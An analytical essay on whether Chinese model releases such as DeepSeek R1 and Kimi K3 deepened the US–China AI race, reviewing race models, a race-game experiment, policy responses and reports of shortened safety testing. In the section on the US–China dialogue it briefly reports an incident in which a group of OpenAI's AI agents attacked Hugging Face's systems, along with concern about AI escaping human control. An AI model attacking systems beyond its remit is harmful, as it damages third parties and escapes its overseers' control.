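When enmity is 0.9, evenly matched rivals take every precaution if decisiveness is 2. Their safety level falls to 0.44 when decisiveness is 5 and to 0.22 when it is 10. In the Armstrong model, their safety level would be zero. The danger of a tie therefore depends on how much a small advantage counts.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that revealing two states' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far apart the states are. If the gap is wide, the weaker state has little to gain by cutting safety, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If the gap is narrow, both cut safety to gain a small advantage. In a very decisive race, the danger from narrow gaps outweighs the benefit from wide ones, so public information is riskier than private information. In a less decisive race, the benefit is larger, so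 public information is safer. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes the riskier of the two at a decisiveness of about 6. When decisiveness is close to zero, neither state takes risks, whatever it knows.

In the basic version of this model, only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster, which is closer to an industry where several developers run powerful systems at once. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. Suppose neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and both states' precautions count equally. The safety level is then 55% of the level when only the winner's precautions count, unless that level was already at the maximum.

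Two Cold War cases illustrate the effects of information. Before Sputnik, American leaders underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and gave their own a low priority. They learned from the launch that the Soviet Union was ahead but within reach, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The US Air Force also wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had only four.

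The missile case supports openness less than it seems to. According to the same account, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the corrected estimate did not end the build-up. The examples are also more about how fast states built things than how many precautions they took. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to change their views much because of any single model.

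R1 showed investors and politicians who had thought China was far behind that a rival was close. In this model, learning that is dangerous if the race is decisive. The race may have been decisive, because Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with improvements to an existing technology, where developers know how effort turns into results, and o1 had shown that reasoning training worked. But it is less clear what counts as winning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another, and the runner-up still sells its models. A small lead matters much more to someone who expects a single breakthrough to settle the competition.

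Beliefs about such a breakthrough also affect enmity, which in these models is high whenever losing would be very bad, even between countries that don't particularly dislike each other. Amodei's claim in January 2025 that the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one therefore implies high enmity.

### A laggard with little to lose

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found that a rival further behind can be more dangerous than one close behind, because it may be willing to gamble.

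In the model, two states gain knowledge of a risky technology over time, partly by luck. A state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can use the technology with no risk and win. Before that, it can wait or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the middle level, it can also use a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, where *e* is enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Because *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose than share a disaster.

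A simplified version with invented numbers shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose the leader will certainly win if the laggard waits. If the laggard uses its technology now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 60% chance of losing to the leader. For the laggard, winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1, and a win for the leader is worth −*e*, where *e* is larger the more hostile the laggard is to the leader. Waiting gives the laggard −*e*, and gambling gives it −0.1 − 0.6*e* on average, so gambling is better whenever *e* is above 0.25. The laggard gambles if it is hostile enough and its technology is good enough to have a real chance of winning.

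A developer that catches up with the leader can get the same performance at less risk, because it now understands the technology better. In one case that Stafford and colleagues examine, the risk of disaster at each attempt falls from 11% to 1%. The developer also has less reason to hurry, because it has a better chance of reaching a safe version first. Closing the gap can therefore lower the chance that the race ends in disaster.

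This result depends on how hostile and how capable the laggard is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is very low, both states wait for the safe version, so there is no danger whether the laggard is behind or has caught up. Between very hostile states, the danger is highest when the laggard is capable enough to gamble but far enough behind to need to, and lower when it is hopelessly behind or equal.

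R1 could fit either half of this pattern. If Chinese developers had been too far behind to compete, R1 was a sign that they had reached the dangerous middle range. If they were already there, it was a step towards parity, which is safer. Knowing that the gap narrowed isn't enough to tell which happened. That would take separate evidence about how hostile the two sides are and what a Chinese developer could gain by deploying a system early.

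Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their low-enmity examples, both states always use their most powerful version if each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Just above 17%, the laggard can be expected to hold back if the two states settle on the safest equilibrium. A small improvement that lowers the risk from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements reduce the danger, and so does any improvement once both states are already using their most powerful versions. Time for safety research is therefore not enough by itself, because a developer may respond to a safer system by using it sooner.

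### Restraint between firms that can watch each other

In the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, each side chooses its precautions once, but real developers can see what a rival does and respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in late September, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time, where 0 is a pause and 1 is racing. They wrote the paper after Amodei and other American AI leaders had called for a slower pace, and asked when firms would slow down without government intervention.

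A safety threshold represents the progress of safety research and of institutions' readiness for powerful AI. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm's system is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster may occur. The hazard stays the same or rises as the system gets further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the system. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

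A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own system improves, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves. The firms' choices depend on the effective hazard, a single number for how much the danger reduces the value of racing from the threshold. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, from one of the paper's examples.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | In the example |
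|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | only racing | below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | only pacing | above 1 |

Pacing means that firms tied at the threshold improve only as fast as it rises. If both race instead, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so racing is worth the risk to both when the hazard is smaller than this. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps improving and taking its customers. When the hazard is between these two values, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down while the other races.

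With a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle region, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing together is worth 0.345. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, it gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 from racing together. Both firms can therefore have good reason to race even though they would prefer to pace together.

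Greater danger makes restraint easier in this model because each firm has more to lose from racing. Faster safety progress and more patient firms help too. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so a disaster that would be terrible for everyone else may still be too unlikely to stop them racing.

The size of the lead matters differently here than in the Armstrong model. Risk depends on how far the leading system is above the safety threshold, regardless of how close the other firm is. In a pacing equilibrium, a leader near the threshold may slow down and let the follower catch up, after which both pace. The leader uses its lead to improve safety, much as Aschenbrenner proposed, but accepts a tie at the end. If safety is too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting and may race permanently, even with a large lead.

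Fudenberg and Koh then added a delay before a firm deploys a new system. Until then, its rival can't see the system, and the system produces neither profit nor risk. Pacing in the middle region now relies on each firm's threat to race if it catches the other racing. With a delay of length *L*, a cheating firm can build a hidden lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead.

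With the same values and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival responds at once, 0.382 after a delay of 0.3, and 0.410 after a delay of 1. Pacing is worth 0.400, so firms have an incentive to cheat when the delay exceeds about 0.61. The delays are in abstract units of time and the parameters don't come from data, so 0.61 can't be read as seven months. Below the lower limit in the table, firms can't sustain pacing even if the rival responds at once, and above the upper limit they can sustain it with any delay.

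A long internal lead makes cooperation harder even if the public lead is short, because a firm can't tell from a rival's products whether the rival is keeping its promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay in detecting a broken promise, and give METR, which tests AI systems, as an example.

Fudenberg and Koh view openness more favourably than Armstrong and colleagues do because the firms in their model can respond to each other. When teams choose only once, learning that a rival is close can only help a team decide how much safety to give up. In a continuing contest, a firm that can see its rival slow down has a reason to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but it would be harder to arrange an outside evaluator for the two countries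 than for two American companies.

### An experiment with a race game

All these models assume that developers calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race by pairing participants recruited online as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

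In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points if the opponent chose Safe and 2 if the opponent chose Unsafe, while a player who chose Safe earned 1 and 0.6 in the same cases. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

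Unsafe moves carried a risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the game. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk under the 60% maximum.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10% version later. Their tables suggest that people chose Unsafe somewhat more often in that version than in the other two, although a figure caption gives the opposite result.

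The results about falling behind and copying the opponent come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. The coefficients below come from their fullest statistical model. The odds column shows how much each factor multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe.

| Factor | Coefficient | Effect on odds | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe last round, player chose Safe | 0.607 | × 1.84 | 0.002 |
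| One step further ahead, after both chose Safe | −0.296 | × 0.74 | 0.048 |
| Change in the effect of being ahead if the player chose Unsafe last round | +0.466 | × 1.59 | 0.011 |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | × 1.24 | below 0.1 |

Players' tendency to copy an opponent is stronger than the effect of being one step ahead or behind. If a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, an opponent's Unsafe move raises that to about 65%. Being one step behind after two Safe moves raises it to about 57%, and being one step ahead lowers it to about 43%.

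The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much less secure. It is barely significant, and not significant at all when the model leaves out the first-round choice. It also applies only after both players chose Safe. If the player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the two coefficients add up to +0.170, so being ahead is associated with more Unsafe choices. In the preregistered type of analysis, neither the opponent's move nor the player's position quite reached significance at the 5% level. The fullest model explains little of the variation in players' choices, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that its coefficients don't isolate cause and effect.

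The game's rules may also have produced some of the falling-behind effect. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn more each round. A country that lost an AI race would not have this protection from a catastrophe. The game had no shared disaster, since each player's moves endangered only that player's own earnings.

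Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled which habits would spread if players imitated more successful players. When the maximum risk was low, always choosing Unsafe worked best. At intermediate risk, it was best to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at high risk, to start with Safe and then copy. The model may explain the copying, but they designed its four habits after seeing the experimental results, so it isn't an independent test.

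The experiment is weak evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, and we can infer very little from it about states. Its players were individuals competing for small sums over about ten rounds. They had no advisers, laws, allies or voters, and they couldn't negotiate. They also knew the odds and could see their opponent's exact position and every move, whereas American and Chinese developers must infer the size of the lead from the systems each side chooses to release.

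### When a smaller lead is more dangerous

If rivals are hostile, a small advantage almost guarantees victory, and each side chooses once with a good idea of how close the other is, then a smaller lead clearly makes the leader take fewer safety precautions. Those are the assumptions of the Armstrong model with full information. Someone who thinks that the first company to build a very powerful system will take everything, and that nobody can verify a promise to slow down, should regard R1 as bad news for safety.

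The conclusion weakens if luck plays a larger part in who wins. Evenly matched rivals may then take every precaution, because a small cut in safety would improve their chances of winning too little. The conclusion can reverse if a hostile rival that is behind has a real chance of winning, since catching up gives that rival a reason to wait. If firms can watch each other and respond, the size of the lead may matter less than how quickly each learns that the other has sped up.

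Most of the later estimates suggest a lead of several months. Which of these cases applies depends on how that lead compares with the time a developer could save by cutting its safety work. If cutting it would save a few weeks, a six-month lead is ample even between bitter rivals, and R1 took away time that the leader didn't need. If it would save most of a year, a six-month lead is already too short for full safety in the Armstrong model.

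All four models also leave out copying. They assume that a follower progresses independently, but a follower that relies on distillation would slow down if the leader held back its best system. A pause would then shorten the lead by less than the length of the pause, although the leader would lose sales while it held the system back.

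## Whether governments raced harder

Governments can add to race pressure by backing larger projects, dropping safety rules, or insisting that the country must not fall behind. The US government did all three in the weeks around R1's release, but R1 may not have been the reason. DeepSeek released it on the day Donald Trump took office, and a new president with different views on AI would have changed policy anyway.

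### Why R1 can't explain Stargate

Checking dates first helps separate a release's effect from what was already under way, because a release can't have caused a decision that officials had already made. For later decisions, the best evidence of the release's effect is whether officials had already planned them. Officials' stated reasons are less reliable, since politicians often cite recent news to justify policies they already wanted.

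Earlier plans show how likely an action was without the release. Suppose officials would have acted with probability *p*₀ without the release and *p*₁ with it, and that the release discouraged nobody from acting. If they do act, the chance that the release made the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

For example, a new chip restriction might have had a 60% chance of happening without R1 and an 80% chance with it. If officials then imposed the restriction, there would be a 25% chance that they would not have done so without R1.

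OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, one day after R1's release. They planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The plans predated even DeepSeek's preview of November 2024. The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI was planning a giant data-centre project with Microsoft under the same name. By the time of the announcement, construction had already begun at the first site, in Abilene, Texas. The announcement was as likely without R1 as with it, so *p*₀ equals *p*₁ and R1's share is zero.

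R1 may have made Stargate harder to defend. TechTarget's early 2025 article *DeepSeek intensifies U.S.-China race for AI supremacy* presents the project as an example of the belief that whoever has the most chips will win. A week after Stargate was announced, R1 gave investors a reason to doubt that belief.

The rivalry was also much older than R1. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told TechTarget that relations with China had begun to sour under President Obama. She expected Trump to intensify the military and geopolitical contest, a forecast that did not depend on DeepSeek.

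### What American officials did after R1

In his "wake-up call" remarks on 27 January, Trump said that American companies needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also welcomed cheaper AI, because companies could get the same results for less money. Overall, he encouraged companies to compete but did not commit the government to any action.

Members of Congress responded more directly. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China. The leaders of the House committee on China asked the administration to consider restricting Nvidia's H20, a chip the company could still sell in China. In April the committee published a report on DeepSeek and questioned Nvidia about its sales in Asia. TechTarget reported that officials also sought to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Hardly anyone in Washington had been discussing DeepSeek before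 R1, so R1 probably prompted most of these inquiries and proposed bans.

R1 explains less of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as "Winning the Race". Trump ordered his staff on 23 January to write a plan within 180 days, three days after R1's release but four days before the market panic. He had already kept a campaign promise to repeal President Biden's main AI order. Even without R1, the United States would almost certainly have had a plan that favoured light regulation.

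R1 may have influenced the plan. The plan recommends that the government encourage American open-weight models and that CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, evaluate Chinese ones. R1's fame as a Chinese open-weight model would help explain both recommendations. The plan also recommends that agencies consider steering AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, but the administration's earlier views could explain that at least as well as R1 does.

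Chip policy moved in both directions:

| Date | Change in American chip policy | Direction | Latest notable release from DeepSeek or Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden administration sets caps on sales to most countries | tighter | V3, December 2024 |
| April 2025 | Trump administration requires licences for H20 sales to China | tighter | R1, January 2025 |
| May 2025 | Trump administration drops the Biden caps | looser | R1, January 2025 |
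| July 2025 | Trump administration agrees to license H20 sales | looser | Kimi K2, three days earlier |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200 | looser | DeepSeek-V3.2, the same month |
| November 2026 | Trump administration restricts chips in overseas data centres | tighter | V4.1 Flash, September 2026 |

R1 probably contributed to the H20 restriction of April 2025, since members of Congress had cited DeepSeek when asking for one. But successive administrations had been tightening export controls since 2022, so a further restriction was likely anyway. The administration later relaxed the H20 rule just after the release of one strong Chinese model and allowed the H200 just after another, so strong releases did not consistently lead to tighter controls.

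### Selling advanced chips to a rival

A government in an all-out race to build AGI first would have little reason to sell its rival the chips needed to build it. If such a government had a 10% chance of approving H200 sales, and a government mainly interested in exports and trade deals had a 50% chance, the approval would be five times as likely under the commercial explanation. These figures are invented, but it is hard to see how the first could be higher than the second.

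The administration defended the chip sales as part of a different contest, won by the country whose chips and software the rest of the world uses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers hooked on American technology. On this view, selling a second-rate chip keeps customers away from Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia. The policy could be sensible, but a race for market share gives developers much less reason to skip safety tests than a race to a decisive breakthrough would.

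Trump's more recent remarks fit a mixture of the two. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he suggested in November 2026 that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would bring in revenue while preserving some of America's advantage. When asked the same week about divisions in his administration over how hard to press China, he said nobody would want to "insult China" just before visiting. He seems to have cared more at that point about a good summit than about a few more weeks of restrictions.

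China's low chip purchases would also be odd in an all-out race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 while they tried to develop their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind. A Chinese government that expected the race to end within two or three years would want every H200 it could get, while one that cared more about not depending on the United States in ten years might well discourage the purchases.

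### How China's government treated DeepSeek

Chinese leaders paid attention to DeepSeek early. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release, a week before the market panic. In February 2025 he was among the business leaders who met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. Official favour seems to have brought closer supervision. Press reports that spring described travel restrictions on some DeepSeek employees.

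The Chinese government may also have influenced which chips DeepSeek used. Chris McGuire, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who assessed V4, says that DeepSeek optimised the model to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. He also cites American officials' claim that DeepSeek trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips. If both reports are right, Chinese officials wanted DeepSeek to help build a market for domestic chips while the company still relied on better American ones for training. Optimising for Huawei's chips would help China become self-sufficient, but it may have slowed DeepSeek down.

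None of this shows that the government was trying to reach AGI first. Its main AI policy, "AI Plus", aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Officials introduced the name in March 2024, before R1. In August 2025 they set a target of 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, but no comparable target for AGI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Indian Express that open-weight models suit this policy because they help AI spread quickly to manufacturers, local governments and smaller companies.

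Open weights are some of the best evidence about the Chinese government's aims, because publishing them also gives the technology to Americans. Dean Ball of OpenAI was surprised that the Chinese state still allowed companies to publish models as good as Kimi K3, according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026). Allowing this makes more sense if Chinese leaders mainly want customers, influence and a more productive economy than if they expect the best model to decide a struggle between the two countries.

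The evidence is weaker against the possibility that Chinese leaders want both AGI and AI throughout the economy. DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI, and a government focused on spreading AI through its economy still has reason to support better models. Senior Chinese AI figures have also shown little interest in slowing down. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports on a Hong Kong forum where they discussed appeals by Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman for a slower pace. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the forum that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gao was arguing for continued AI development, not for a plan to beat the United States to AGI. But if American developers slowed down while Chinese ones continued,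 the gap would close with or without such a plan.

Michael Horowitz, another Council on Foreign Relations fellow, thinks adoption is the more important contest. A cheap open model that is good enough can spread widely, especially in poorer countries, even if American models remain better. If he is right, the two governments are competing hard, but neither needs to be first to a new capability, and a few months of extra testing would put neither at much of a disadvantage.

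### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think American politicians are helping to start the race they describe. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, makes a version of this argument in *An open letter to David Sacks*. He urges the United States to consider working with China on AI for the global good instead of creating a new cold war with no clear winner.

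In this argument, each side acts on what it believes about the other. American officials say they must win, so Chinese officials conclude that the United States is speeding up and spend more. The Americans then see the extra spending, which seems to prove them right.

How much this matters depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose American talk leads China to believe, wrongly, that the United States has increased its effort by one unit, and each side responds to any increase by the other with an increase half as large. China adds 0.5 units, the United States responds with 0.25, China adds another 0.125, and so on. In total, China adds about 0.67 units and the United States about 0.33. If each side responds with only a tenth as much, China adds about 0.10 and the United States 0.01, so the talk hardly matters. The mistaken belief in a missile gap during the Cold War shows that a stronger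 reaction is possible.

The usual reply is that governments respond mostly to what rivals do. Chinese officials can see American chip controls and data centres without listening to speeches, and American officials can test Chinese models. If the race is already real, refusing to call it one would only leave one side unprepared. The United States was also acting on the rivalry long before R1, when it imposed export controls in October 2022.

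Chip controls probably do more than speeches to convince China that it needs its own suppliers. Some evidence also suggests that talk alone has a limited effect, since American executives' calls for a slower pace did not persuade the experts in Hong Kong. But talk can still matter inside a country. An American developer that wants to avoid regulation has a better argument if the president says that winning is what counts. So there is a case for more careful language even if Chinese leaders don't believe everything American politicians say.

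### The reception of Kimi K3

Within a day of Kimi K3's announcement in July 2026, commentators had offered very different explanations of what the United States had done wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called K3 "how you lose the AI race" and warned against regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and Marcus questioned why American companies were spending so much more than Chinese ones.

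Sacks had opposed heavy AI regulation long before K3, and the model gave him a new example to cite. It was a poor example because by July 2026 the administration had spent eighteen months removing federal obstacles to AI development. Some states had passed AI laws, but Sacks would need to show that these had slowed American developers. In his letter, Marcus rejects the claim that regulation explains China's progress and accuses Sacks of using events to promote his favourite points.

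K3 could still have helped his side win the argument. Semafor cites a Bloomberg columnist who thought China's advances might be a "gift" to American AI firms because they strengthened the case against regulation. After a strong Chinese release, an undecided politician might give more weight to the harm from delay, even if the release gave no evidence about which rules were causing the delay.

Others used K3 to argue for more government intervention. News Anyway reports that Ball expected that the administration's best move would be to create "regulatory risk" for companies that use Chinese open-weight models. He later said this was a prediction and not a recommendation. Sacks called the idea unacceptable and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. The Week's *AI* reports that about 200 smaller technology companies also opposed restrictions,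 arguing that these would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading.

The possible restrictions were not new either. According to The Week, officials had considered an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. K3 revived the idea. The White House also accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models, but it had already made that charge against Chinese actors generally in April, the day before DeepSeek released V4. That earlier charge can't have been a reaction to surprise at V4, though officials may have known that a release was close.

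On 27 July, Chinese officials responded to the allegations against Moonshot by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism", The Indian Express reports. The newspaper also describes an American investigation into whether Moonshot illegally obtained advanced chips. Unlike Sacks's remarks, an investigation can lead to penalties. K3 made both governments more hostile in public.

The restrictions of November 2026 are the strongest candidate for a lasting effect on policy. According to Head Topics, they require licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt companies based in the United States. K3 probably made the rule somewhat more likely or brought it forward, but it was one cause among several. The connection is plausible because the White House had alleged in July that Moonshot used restricted chips in Thailand. However, the House of Representatives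 had passed a bill to control remote access to American chips in September 2024, before R1 or K3 existed. A scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive to resign had also strained relations within the administration over chip exports in the weeks around the new rule.

Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, lists three questions that American policymakers faced after K3: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to use American AI. None is mainly about building a more powerful system sooner. Restricting access to American models could even slow Chinese progress by making distillation harder.

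### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, before R1. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng discussed them again on 20 September 2026, two months after K3. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) describes this as the countries' first AI dialogue under their trade talks. Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the agreement left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report.

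Bessent said he was concerned about AI systems escaping human control and about attacks by non-state groups. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he referred to the July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, and that he said AI labs could slow down whenever they chose. The incident explains the subject of the talks better than K3 does. K3 may still have made the talks seem more worthwhile, because discussing the dangers of advanced AI with a government is less useful when its companies are years from building it.

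The two governments had little to show for the agreement by December. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China's account of the meeting called for coordination on AI safety and human control. But it describes only an agreement in principle to explore the incident channel, whereas in September both governments had announced an agreement to create one.

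After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. This would be a real limit if both armed forces observed it, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

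The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public account of it seems to have appeared by early December. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Governments sometimes hold such talks privately, so the meeting may still have happened, but the lack of a public account makes real progress less likely.

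Chinese experts have suggested ways to revive the effort. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that the two sides should agree on what an AI accident is and which accidents they must report. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Abiri's proposal would affect safety margins more directly, because reporting accidents only helps after something has gone wrong. Accident reports also would not reveal that a developer had secretly sped up, and firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need that information to slow down together.

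Both governments are still competing even as they cooperate. The new chip restrictions took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China had threatened countermeasures two days earlier. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that, the day after the meeting, Trump said the countries could work together on safeguards but added, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred abbreviation for superintelligence. This is close to the belief that makes a small lead so dangerous in the race models. If Trump acts on it, talks about accidents will not remove the incentive to hurry.

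### How much of the rise the releases explain

Government pressure to race probably rose moderately between January 2025 and December 2026, and more in the United States than in China. American officials spoke more often about winning, removed rules, backed enormous data centres and investigated Chinese companies. But they also let China buy better chips than before and resumed talks about AI risks, which they would have been unlikely to do in an all-out race to AGI. Chinese officials gave AI companies more support and attention, but most of their known policies concerned AI adoption and domestic chips.

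The Chinese releases probably explain less than half of the American increase, perhaps about a quarter. The largest changes, Stargate and the turn against regulation, began before R1 could have influenced them. R1 and K3 had more effect on congressional inquiries, accusations against particular companies and proposals to restrict Chinese models. They also gave people who already wanted less regulation a new argument. The releases' share would be higher if officials had been ready to regulate developers and dropped the idea because of R1 or K3, but the public record contains little sign of that.

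V4 provides a rough check on this estimate. McGuire notes that it caused much less alarm than R1, yet the White House was already escalating its distillation accusations that week, and the State Department had told diplomats to raise the issue abroad. The pressure therefore continued without a new shock. A nationalised project to concentrate China's computing power, or an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, would be much stronger evidence of a race to AGI than anything either government is publicly known to have done in these two years.

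## Whether developers reduced their safety margins

Governments can make a race feel more urgent, but developers decide how long to test a system and when to release it. If R1 and its successors made American developers less careful, those developers might have tested their models for less time, released them earlier than planned, weakened their written safety commitments, or adopted rules that let them relax their safeguards when a rival does.

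Each of these can have innocent causes. A company may need less time for testing because its tests have become faster, and it may release early by shortening its marketing schedule. American developers also compete with one another, usually more closely than with anyone in China, so it matters which rival, if any, a company was responding to.

### Earlier releases after R1

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to R1 on 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell. According to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*, he called R1 impressive for the price, welcomed the competition and said "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In the same post he promised "much better models", as Axios reported in *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025).

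Altman's post is the most direct evidence that R1 changed a leading developer's plans, because he had the authority to change them. But he also had a reason to sound energetic on a day when investors were doubting American AI companies, and he named neither the releases nor the dates. In the week of R1's release, Mowshowitz already expected o3-mini, a small reasoning model, within a few weeks and the full o3 within a month or two. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an OpenAI announcement from 15 April, lists o3-mini among the company's released models but not o3. At least one major model, o3, therefore took longer than Mowshowitz had expected before Altman's post.

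Amodei did not announce any such hurry. He wrote that many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated". In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said Anthropic had thought for over a year that DeepSeek was probably the most capable Chinese developer. Before R1 he had counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and afterwards he added one Chinese company. By that count, each of those American companies already had two to four close rivals before R1.

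### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The eight people familiar with the tests who spoke to the newspaper also described less thorough testing and fewer resources for reducing risks (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the new schedule "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

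City AM and TechBriefly both published short summaries of another newspaper's report, but they differ on who OpenAI was racing. City AM names Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, all American companies, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasises open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek. Because both accounts are secondhand and brief, neither is good evidence of OpenAI's motives.

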